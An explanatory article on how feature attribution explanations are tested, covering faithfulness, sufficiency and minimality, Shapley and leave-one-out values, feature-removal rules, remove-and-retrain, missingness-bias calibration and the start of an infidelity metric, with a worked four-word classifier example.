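# Faithfulness, sufficiency and minimality as tests of feature attribution

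## Feature attribution and the three tests

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring or selecting the features that produced it. A feature is any unit that an explanation can name, such as a word in a review, a patch of an image, a column in a table of loan applications, or an internal component of a neural network. A clinician may use such an explanation to check that a diagnosis depends on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to find the spurious cue that caused an error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an explanation misleads either user if it misdescribes the model.

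Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they rank the features identically. When explanations conflict, we need a way to test them. Researchers commonly require an explanation to match the model's behaviour (faithfulness), to support the output or predict the model's responses when used alone (sufficiency), and to include no more features than necessary (minimality).

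### Scores, masks, attribution vectors and rationales

To test an explanation, researchers first reduce the model's output to a number, the score s(x). For a classifier, this is usually the probability the model assigns to its own answer on input x, or the logit, the raw number the model later converts into a probability. The answer being scored stays fixed when the input changes. If a classifier labels a review positive, s remains the score for "positive" even on shortened versions that the classifier would label negative.

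An attribution vector lists each feature's contribution to the score as a single number. The number is negative if the feature lowers the score.

A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to remove. With d features there are 2^d masks, from the one that keeps everything to the one that removes everything. Removal always involves a replacement rule, such as deleting a word or putting an average value in its place. Many attribution methods share a simple picture of what happens under a mask. They approximate the score by

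$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i,$$

where z_i is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it removes it, φ_i is the attribution of feature i, and φ_0 is the score with every feature removed. Sarpong and Commey describe this sum as the common language of several of the best-known methods, which differ in how they compute the numbers φ_i. An attribution vector read this way is a very small model of the large one, and it treats contributions as things that simply add.

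A rationale is a set of features given as the explanation, without numerical scores. Human annotators can produce one directly by highlighting the sentences that support a label. Some models also produce one directly, using one part to extract a snippet and a second part that predicts the label from that snippet alone. More often, researchers derive a rationale from an attribution vector using the top-k rule, which ranks the features by attribution, keeps the k highest and discards the scores.

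The conversion is convenient but discards the size of each feature's score, so a feature that carries nearly the whole score looks the same as one that was only just included. The vector also doesn't determine k, which has to be chosen separately. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets with human-marked rationales, sets k for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales. Because this makes the result depend on a particular threshold, the benchmark also averages results over several lengths.

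### A classifier with four words

Consider a classifier that reads a review for four words, A, B, C and D, each either present or absent. A and B are synonyms, say "superb" and "excellent", and the model needs only one of them. The score is 8 if A or B is present, plus 3 if C is present, plus 1 if D is present:

$$s(z) = 8\max(z_A, z_B) + 3z_C + z_D.$$

The output is "positive" when the score is at least 4. The review to explain contains all four words, so its score is 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. A removed word counts as absent, and with no words the score is 0.

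How much did each word contribute? The most direct approach is the leave-one-out value: the fall in the score when one feature alone is removed from the full input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define input attribution in exactly this way, as the score on the full input minus the score with one token replaced by a baseline that represents absence. For the four words:

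- Without A, the review still contains B, so the score stays at 12 and the value of A is 0.
- Without B, the review still contains A, so the value of B is also 0.
- Without C, the score is 9, so the value of C is 3.
- Without D, the score is 11, so the value of D is 1.

The leave-one-out vector is therefore (0, 0, 3, 1). Each entry correctly gives the effect of one deletion, but the entries add up to 4 when the score is 12. The missing 8 points are the ones that come from A and B. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit-scoring case with the same structure. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, correcting only one of two adverse factors leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor's individual effect includes the penalty.

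Words that affect the score only in combination produce the opposite distortion. If a model gives 1 point when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, removing either word lowers the score by 1. The leave-one-out values are therefore 1 and 1, which add up to twice the score.

Shapley values deal with both cases by averaging. They come from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and the value v(S) of a set S is the score with only S kept, minus the score with nothing kept. Start from the empty input, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the score rises when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that rise over all possible orders. In symbols, with N for the full set of d features,

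$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

Four words can be added in 24 orders. When A comes before B, it raises the score by 8. When it comes after B, it adds nothing, because B has already added the 8 points. A comes before B in 12 of the 24 orders, so its average contribution is 8 × 12/24 = 4, and B's is also 4. C always adds 3 and D always adds 1, so the Shapley vector is (4, 4, 3, 1).

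The formula gives the same number for A. The sets that contain neither A nor B are the empty set, {C}, {D} and {C, D}, with weights 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12. These add up to 1/2, and half of 8 is 4.

There is another route to this vector that avoids orders altogether. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the proceeds satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total. Applied to attributions, this is the sum property, the requirement that they add up to the difference between the score and its baseline.
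- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, the shares in it are the sums of the shares in the two.

The review classifier is the sum of three small games, worth 8, 3 and 1 points. In the first game, C and D change nothing, so they get 0, while A and B are interchangeable, so they must split the 8 points equally. C gets all 3 points in the second game, and D gets the 1 point in the third. The totals for A, B, C and D are again (4, 4, 3, 1).

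The proof of uniqueness works in a similar way. In Sarpong and Commey's sketch, every game is a weighted sum of games that award points only when all members of some set are present. In each of those games, the conditions require the members to split the points equally. For example, "8 points for A or B" equals 8 for A, plus 8 for B, minus 8 for having both, so A's share is 8 − 4 = 4.

An exact Shapley calculation takes more computation than leaving out one feature at a time because it needs the score under all 2^d masks. The review has only 16 masks, but the calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, so practitioners sample random orders instead.

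With k = 2, the top-k rule turns the vector (4, 4, 3, 1) into the rationale {A, B} and (0, 0, 3, 1) into {C, D}, so the two rationales have no word in common. Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out values describe single deletions from the complete review, while Shapley values describe average additions across every stage of building it up. They differ because A and B interact. Heat maps colour each word by its attribution, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify an assumption behind them that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. This holds for C and D but not for A and B, and a list with one number per word cannot show their interaction.

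### What each test requires

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. No one can observe that process directly, so most tests measure how the model's score moves when features change. If an attribution vector gives a word 3 points, removing the word should lower the score by about 3 points. If a rationale names two words, removing both should lower the score substantially, and the size of that drop is the rationale's comprehensiveness.

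Even then, the reader must choose how to interpret an explanation, a point central to Shanklin and colleagues' argument. A rationale can mean that the output depends on the named features, or that those features are enough to support it. An attribution vector can be read as a prediction of how each change will affect the score, as a ranking, or only as a way to identify the top entries. Different interpretations require different tests, and the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

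Sufficiency concerns what the explanation can do by itself. For a rationale, the test is to keep the named features, remove the rest of the input, and check whether the score holds. For an attribution vector, the test is to predict the score under masks that were not used to compute the vector, using only its numbers and no further access to the model. Removal tests cannot replace retention tests. Suppose a film review makes ten favourable remarks and an annotator highlights two. Those two may be enough to establish that the review is positive, but deleting them leaves eight others that support the same conclusion. DeYoung and colleagues build their benchmark around this possibility. They say human rationales should be sufficient for a prediction but may not be comprehensive, so for some datasets they paid annotators to mark all the supporting evidence.

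Minimality is there to close a loophole. A rationale that names every feature passes both kinds of test without telling anyone anything. Keep everything it names and the input is unchanged, so the score does not fall at all. Remove everything it names and nothing remains to hold the score up. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, observe that the entire input always counts as a sufficient explanation, and give this as the reason researchers look for the smallest sets that still pass. (An attribution vector cannot slip through so easily, since it can give every feature a number and get the numbers wrong. It can still be too long for anyone to use.)

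A short explanation is of little use, however, if it fails the other two tests. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on FICO's HELOC dataset of applications for home-equity credit. The model adds up one small curve per feature, which makes it unusually easy to inspect, and a user looking at the curves might conclude that feature 1 alone determines a positive output. This one-feature explanation is wrong, because small changes in feature 15 or feature 18 can flip the classification. The problem extends to features inside a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that a faithful account of a network's internals can be too large to understand, while a minimal one may omit variables that matter on rare inputs.

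### Faithfulness and plausibility

None of the three tests measures plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

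On their view, human judgement of explanations therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Comparison with human-marked rationales fails for a related reason. Explanations score well on it when they show how the model ought to have decided, but a model that decided badly also needs explaining.

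Measuring whether explanations help people do their work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they could tell from the type of highlighting whether the model was correct. The highlights would still have nothing to do with how the model decided.

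The case is invented, but real methods can also score well on plausibility and poorly on measured faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each token, with simple gradients and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the large model's outputs on altered inputs. Attention agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets, but scored below both other methods on comprehensiveness on all seven. For film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people (the area under a precision–recall curve, where higher is better) against LIME's 0.280, but 0.129 for comprehensiveness against LIME's 0.187. On two datasets, LIME led on both measures. So, at least if comprehensiveness is a fair measure of faithfulness, agreement with people is weak evidence of whether a method is faithful, whether that agreement is high or low.

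A heat map that looks wrong is just as hard to interpret. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, discuss an image that a model labels as a bird. If the heat map highlights the background, the model may be relying on the background or the explanation method may have failed, and we can't tell which by inspection alone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the follow-up to Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in explanations an ethical issue.

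Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no, and to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs. An explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so a critic can always find some input on which it departs from the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both this graded notion and their separation of faithfulness from plausibility.

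### One word, several meanings

Inconsistent terminology causes misreadings. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Dembinsky and colleagues had to sort the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups before they could compare them.

Some of the confusion concerns sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues present sufficiency and comprehensiveness as their two measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues count sufficiency among the ways of making faithfulness precise. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) treats it as one of several dimensions of faithfulness. This usage is reasonable, since "these features are enough" is a claim about the model and can be true or false. But keeping the two terms separate makes it easier to see which claim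 a given number supports. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness differently, requiring a faithful attribution to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone applies it.

DeYoung and colleagues' "sufficiency" score is easy to misread because a lower score means the rationale is more sufficient. The score is the fall in the model's probability when only the rationale remains, so "sufficiency gap" is a safer name for it.

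Researchers who study circuits, sets of internal components claimed to carry out a behaviour, use the words differently. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which set the pattern for much of this work, a circuit is faithful if it performs about as well on its own as the full model. Researchers who work on text rationales would call that sufficiency. Usage also varies among circuit papers. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports faithfulness and sufficiency as separate measurements.

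"Completeness" is the term used least consistently. In the attribution literature it usually means the sum property, which Shapley values have and the leave-one-out values of the review classifier lack. In circuit research it means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues note that other authors use it as a synonym for faithfulness. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a further sense, whether the named components still do their job on prompts that were not used to choose them.

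| Term | Meaning | Other names and uses |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation matches the model's behaviour | "Fidelity", sometimes "completeness"; in circuit research, usually the performance of the circuit alone |
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in the score after removal of the rationale; higher is better | Close to "necessity" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
| Sufficiency | The explanation, used alone, supports the output or predicts the model's responses | A form of faithfulness for DeYoung and colleagues; "faithfulness" in *Interpretability in the Wild* |
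| Sufficiency gap | Fall in the score when only the rationale remains; lower is better | "Sufficiency" for DeYoung and colleagues |
| Minimality | The explanation names no more features than it needs | Related to "sparsity", "compactness" and "parsimony" |
| Sum property | Attributions add up to the score minus its baseline | "Completeness", "efficiency", "local accuracy" |
| Circuit completeness | The circuit includes every component that the model uses for the behaviour | "Completeness" |
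| Plausibility | People find the explanation convincing | "Persuasiveness" |

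## How features are removed from an input

Comprehensiveness, leave-one-out values and Shapley values all depend on how a model scores inputs with features missing, but most models cannot accept such inputs. A convolutional image network, for instance, slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that nobody can simply leave pixels out for the network to ignore, so the result of any removal depends on the rule for replacing them.

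### Replacement rules

Researchers use several rules, and each one tests something slightly different.

- Deletion: the researcher cuts a word out and closes the gap. This shows how the model scores the shorter text, which may be ungrammatical or have a new meaning. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves praise.
- Mask token: a placeholder symbol takes the word's place. This shows what the model does when the input marks a gap without revealing what filled it.
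- Zero or mean value: a black pixel, a vector of zeros or the average of a table column stands in for the real value. This shows how the score would change if the feature had that particular value. Black is a colour like any other, so nothing guarantees that a model treats it as neutral.
- Blur: the researcher smooths a region of an image, which destroys its fine detail but keeps its rough colours and shapes. This shows whether the model needs the detail.
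- Sampling: the researcher draws substitute values many times and averages the scores. Draws from the marginal distribution follow how common each value is overall. Draws from the conditional distribution also take account of the features that remain. This shows what the model would output on average for someone who did not know the removed values.
- Attention masking: transformers pass information between tokens through attention, and the researcher switches off attention to the removed tokens. In image transformers, which treat patches as tokens, the researcher can drop the patches altogether. This shows what the model computes from the remaining tokens alone.

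The choice matters even for the four-word review classifier, whose score is 12 when all four words are present. Suppose that half of all reviews contain A and B, always together, and that C and D are unrelated to them. Now remove both A and B:

- Deletion leaves only C and D, so the score falls by 8, to 4.
- Drawing A and B separately, each at its own frequency, brings back at least one of them in three draws out of four. The average score is 4 + 8 × 3/4 = 10, a fall of 2.
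- Drawing from the conditional distribution brings back both words or neither, with equal odds. The average score is 4 + 8 × 1/2 = 8, a fall of 4.

These numbers are all correct. They differ because deletion compares the review with one that lacks both words, while sampling compares it with a range of reviews, some of which contain them.

Conditional sampling produces the most realistic inputs, but it can give credit to a word that the model never uses. For example, suppose the words A and B always occur together, and the model uses only B. If we keep A and remove everything else, every draw restores B, so A looks sufficient by itself.

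### Out-of-distribution inputs

Removing features usually produces an out-of-distribution input, meaning one that doesn't come from the distribution of the training data. The model's score may then fall because the input is strange rather than because information is missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose because the altered images differ from those it was trained on. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and most of the original drop occurred because the altered images differed from the training images.

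Blacking out parts of an image can bias a classifier towards particular classes. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Over many images with half the patches blacked out, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Jain and colleagues named this distortion missingness bias.

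The choice of what replaces removed features affects both how explanations are made and how they are tested. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same network with eight different replacement colours, and the top features agreed across colours hardly more than random selections would. They then removed the top features identified by each of four explanations: the network's own, one from a copy trained with another random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random one. All four removals changed the network's predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own explanation from a random one and gave little evidence about either.

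In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say that the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs needs a stronger argument. For a single trained model, they say, the score clearly fell because some features were replaced. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

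Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations based on inputs unlike any in training are "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Readers take an attribution to show what the model has learned from its data to treat as evidence. But the data don't teach the model how to treat such unfamiliar inputs, so its output on them depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, and on the model prior, the leanings built into the model before it sees the data.

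One example is a BERT language model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with the mask token and measures how much the model's output changes. Every explanation therefore compares the model's output for a word with its output for a lone mask token. That token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model can't have learned from that data what to output for it.

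The review classifier shows the same problem in a longer input. If A and B always occur together in the training reviews, three different models fit the data equally well. One adds 8 points if either word is present, another adds 4 points for each, and a third adds 8 points only if both are present. They agree on every training review. Delete A alone, however, and the score falls by 0, 4 or 8 points. The leave-one-out value is a true fact about whichever model training happened to produce, but the data did nothing to determine it. (Conditional sampling would hide the difference, since it would put A back each time.)

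### Inflating scores without changing explanations

If a model's behaviour on masked inputs is unconnected to its behaviour on ordinary ones, someone should be able to change one without changing the other. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, from the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, without changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

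They began by training a case detector, a second BERT model that recognises what kind of text it has received. The text can be an ordinary input, a rationale for some label with everything else removed, or the remainder after someone has removed the rationale for some label. With two labels this makes five cases. They then wrapped the original classifier as follows:

- For an ordinary input, the wrapper returns the classifier's own output.
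- For a rationale alone, it gives the rationale's label a probability of 1.
- For a remainder, it gives that label a probability of 0 and another label a probability of 1.

Each rationale was the top 10% of tokens under some attribution method. The wrapper did not change the predictions on ordinary film reviews (the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 92.4 before and after), and the highlighted words generally stayed the same. But comprehensiveness for attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89.

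There is a ceiling on how far the two scores can rise together. Let c be the probability that the model gives its answer on the full input, p the probability from the rationale alone, and q the probability from the remainder. Comprehensiveness is c − q. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of the sufficiency gap so that higher is better, which makes it p − c. Adding the two cancels c:

$$(c - q) + (p - c) = p - q.$$

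Since p and q are probabilities, the sum can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model is certain of its answer when given the rationale alone and certain that the answer is wrong when given the remainder. The wrapper behaves this way whenever the detector is right. Comprehensiveness can be at most c and sufficiency at most 1 − c, so a more confident model has a higher maximum comprehensiveness and a lower maximum sufficiency.

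| Rationales for film reviews | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum of both scores, original | Sum of both scores, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the wrapped model with LIME rationales reached a sum of 1.00. Most of the gain on film reviews came from comprehensiveness, because the original model was still 77.7% confident on average after the rationale was removed, and the wrapper could reduce that confidence to nearly zero. Detector mistakes account for most of the remaining shortfall from 1.

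The most damaging result is that randomly chosen words scored a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's score without it.

The scores correctly describe how the wrapped model responds when someone removes the highlighted words, but no ordinary review would trigger that behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can score high even if it has nothing to do with how the model handles real reviews, and that a leaderboard based on these scores would reward work on the wrong problem. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, since few researchers would wrap a model like this.

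### Choosing a rule and training on masked inputs

One response is to look for the removal rule that disturbs the model least. Hase and colleagues compared five rules on sentiment classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each. They removed the same random tokens under every rule, between 20% and 80% of the text, so they could attribute any difference in accuracy to the rule.

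Attention masking and the mask token were the best rules for removing features. The better of the two beat the next-best rule by up to 5.48 points. For BERT on sentiment, vectors of zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Sampling replacement words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, even though it should produce the most natural inputs. Perhaps the fluent replacements add evidence for another label.

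Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer kept its original prediction, or moved to a related class, when they dropped image patches instead of painting over them. The transformer's own LIME explanation did better than the other three explanations in the removal test that had failed on the ResNet. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also recommends dropping tokens, after a ResNet-50 misclassified masked images that transformers still classified correctly.

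Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four rules on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of attributed importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower number means a faster fall and so a better explanation. Some of their results were:

| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
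|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead under every rule for removing features, and where they swap places their confidence intervals overlap. The gap between the methods and a random order changes a great deal with the rule. With black patches, the best method beats a random order by 0.009 and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods lead by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the rule, which is a slightly broader claim than these results support. The wrong rule can make good explanations look worthless, at least on this model, which had only moderate accuracy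 (57% over three classes).

Hase and colleagues preferred to change the model. In their counterfactual training, each batch contains every example twice, once intact and once with most of its tokens removed at random, both with the same label, so masked inputs become part of the training distribution. Over six datasets, test accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. The training also nearly eliminated the differences between the removal rules.

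Explanations of these models often score worse. Hase and colleagues tested a search that tries random rationales and keeps the best one. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of its rationales fell from 55.8 points for ordinary models to 31.6 for the specially trained ones. On the sentence-pair task SNLI, the sufficiency gap rose from −1.5 points to 15.4. They argue that when masked inputs are strange, it's easier to find some set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. If so, part of the ordinary models' better scores was an artefact, and it would be a mistake to prefer these models because they seem easier to explain.

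The remedy has to come before deployment, though, so someone who wants to explain an existing model would have to replace the model to use it. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that the remedy removes every influence of the seed and the prior.

### Removing and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is Hooker and colleagues' method for testing attributions after the model has been built. It works in four steps:

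1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training set, five times over to average out chance.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall means that the attributions found more of the useful pixels.

Because training and test images are now altered in the same way, the model has already seen the mean colour in training. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that put the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

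Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on real photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions over noisy copies of the image, did much better.

One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one that the attributions explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, and if it doesn't fall, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant. The review classifier shows why redundancy is a problem. If A is removed from every review, a retrained model can rely on B, so accuracy doesn't fall. If both are removed, the new model may learn to use a fifth word that the original ignored. Accuracy would then stay high even though the original model's score had dropped by 8 points out of 12.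 ROAR measures the information left in the data, so it provides only indirect evidence about any one model.

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the pattern of removals can itself reveal the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, a method that trains one network to select features and another to predict from the selection. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel doesn't contain enough evidence for that accuracy, but the selecting network had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. A network retrained on such selections can also learn the code, so ROAR would not detect the problem.

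Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on inputs with each feature kept or hidden by a coin toss. Because these random masks carry no information about the label, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which features are hidden. It estimates how well any subset of features predicts the label, and a rationale that encodes the label in its choice of features should score badly.

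Hsia and colleagues also passed this test with rationales that use nothing about the model except its predicted label. They highlighted the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy against the classifier's 92.5%, just inside the 10% drop they allowed before counting a rationale as coded. With 100 words, it reached 92.4%. Hase and colleagues add that EVAL-X shares ROAR's basic limitation, since the evaluator isn't the model being explained.

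A more recent criticism is that ROAR scores may depend on the shape of the removed region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's faults. Blurred maps remove pixels in solid blocks, which destroys more of a photograph than removing scattered pixels does. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained after the removal of a random half of the pixels reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Neither kind of removal uses the model, so part of a good ROAR score may come from the smoothness of the map.

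F-Fidelity (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines elements of these approaches. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on random masks, regardless of the explanation being tested, and never removes a larger share of the input during the test than it did in fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues evaluated the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. For Grad-CAM explanations of small photographs, plain removal and ROAR ranked the noisy versions largely in reverse, with correlations of −0.81 and −0.99, where 1 is the correct order. F-Fidelity reached 0.60. It also did better in most other settings, including a correlation of 1.00 on a second image dataset. However, it also tests an altered copy of the model.

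### Missingness bias calibration

The newest work leaves the network alone and corrects its outputs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, start from calibration, the property that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the predictions that a calibrated model makes with 90% confidence, 90% are correct. They prove that, for the usual training loss, the predictive power a set of features appears to have breaks down as

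$$\text{predictive power} = \text{baseline bias} + \text{information about the label} - \text{calibration error}.$$

The baseline bias is the error in the model's output when every feature is missing. The calibration error is the error when only the chosen features remain, so a set of features can look weak merely because removing the others makes the model over- or underconfident.

Decker and colleagues found substantial calibration errors when features were removed by mean replacement, zeros or blur. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on intact inputs. For a vision transformer with features replaced by zeros, this raised the worst error from 0.262 to 0.306. Their method, ReCalX, uses a different constant for each level of removal and cut the error to 0.008. Explanations also became more stable under tiny changes to the input. On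 a dataset about electricity prices, retraining the model without the three highest-ranked features raised its loss by 33% when the ranking was made after correction, compared with 24% for the original ranking.

That last test relies on retraining, so it has the weaknesses already described. Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but the bound is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence it includes a constant of about 4.9, while the mean squared difference between two sets of Shapley values for a probability can't exceed 4. The case for ReCalX is therefore mainly experimental.

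Dividing every logit by the same number never changes which one is highest, so ReCalX can't correct a model that picks the wrong class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) address this failure in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In their example, a model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant patches and leave the tumour visible. They measure missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and how often it does so on masked inputs. The divergence is zero when the frequencies match.

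The MCal correction passes the logits z through a linear map Wz + b, fitted so that masked inputs receive the label the model gave the intact input. Ideally, each level of removal has its own map. On chest X-rays, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining, but retraining did better on brain scans. Attention masking, which had worked well for Jain and colleagues on ordinary photographs, barely helped on the X-rays, leaving the bias at 0.150. On a table of breast cancer data, a model's built-in handling of missing values doubled the bias. A removal method that seems natural for an architecture therefore still needs to be checked on the specific model.

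Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in the outputs, since such a simple map can correct it. However, their measure uses only class totals, so a model whose errors in opposite directions cancelled out would seem unbiased. They also report better sufficiency gaps for explanations of corrected models, but they trained the correction to preserve the original answer when features are missing. A small sufficiency gap means that the answer is preserved in this way, so some improvement was likely whatever the explanation. Like ROAR, though to a much smaller degree, MCal also changes the model under study, so the attributions describe the network and its correction together.

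MCal needs the model's logits, which companies that offer large language models over the internet don't always provide. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how language models explain themselves, doubts that removal tests are reliable for such models. A large model may answer from knowledge stored in its weights, in which case masking the relevant words doesn't change the answer. An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the explanation contained the wrong words or that the model didn't need the text. The altered text may also trigger behaviour that the original never would, or contain artefacts that the model can exploit.

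## Testing whether attributions match changes in the model's output

After choosing a replacement rule, researchers can compare an explanation with the model in two ways, which Shanklin and colleagues call correspondence and dependence. Correspondence tests compare the attribution values with changes in the model's score, while dependence tests check only whether the score changes when the top features are removed. Both can be used on the review classifier, whose score is 8 if A or B is present, plus 3 for C and 1 for D. The examples below delete words from the full review, which scores 12.

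### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far the predicted changes lie from the observed ones:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here φ is the attribution vector and I is a random change to the input. For words, I has a 1 for each word removed and a 0 for each word kept, so the product I^⊤φ is the sum of the removed words' attributions. The calculation has four steps:

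1. Draw a mask from a chosen distribution.
2. Add up the attributions of the removed features. This is the predicted fall in the score.
3. Run the model on the altered input to find the actual fall.
4. Square the difference, and average the squares over many masks.

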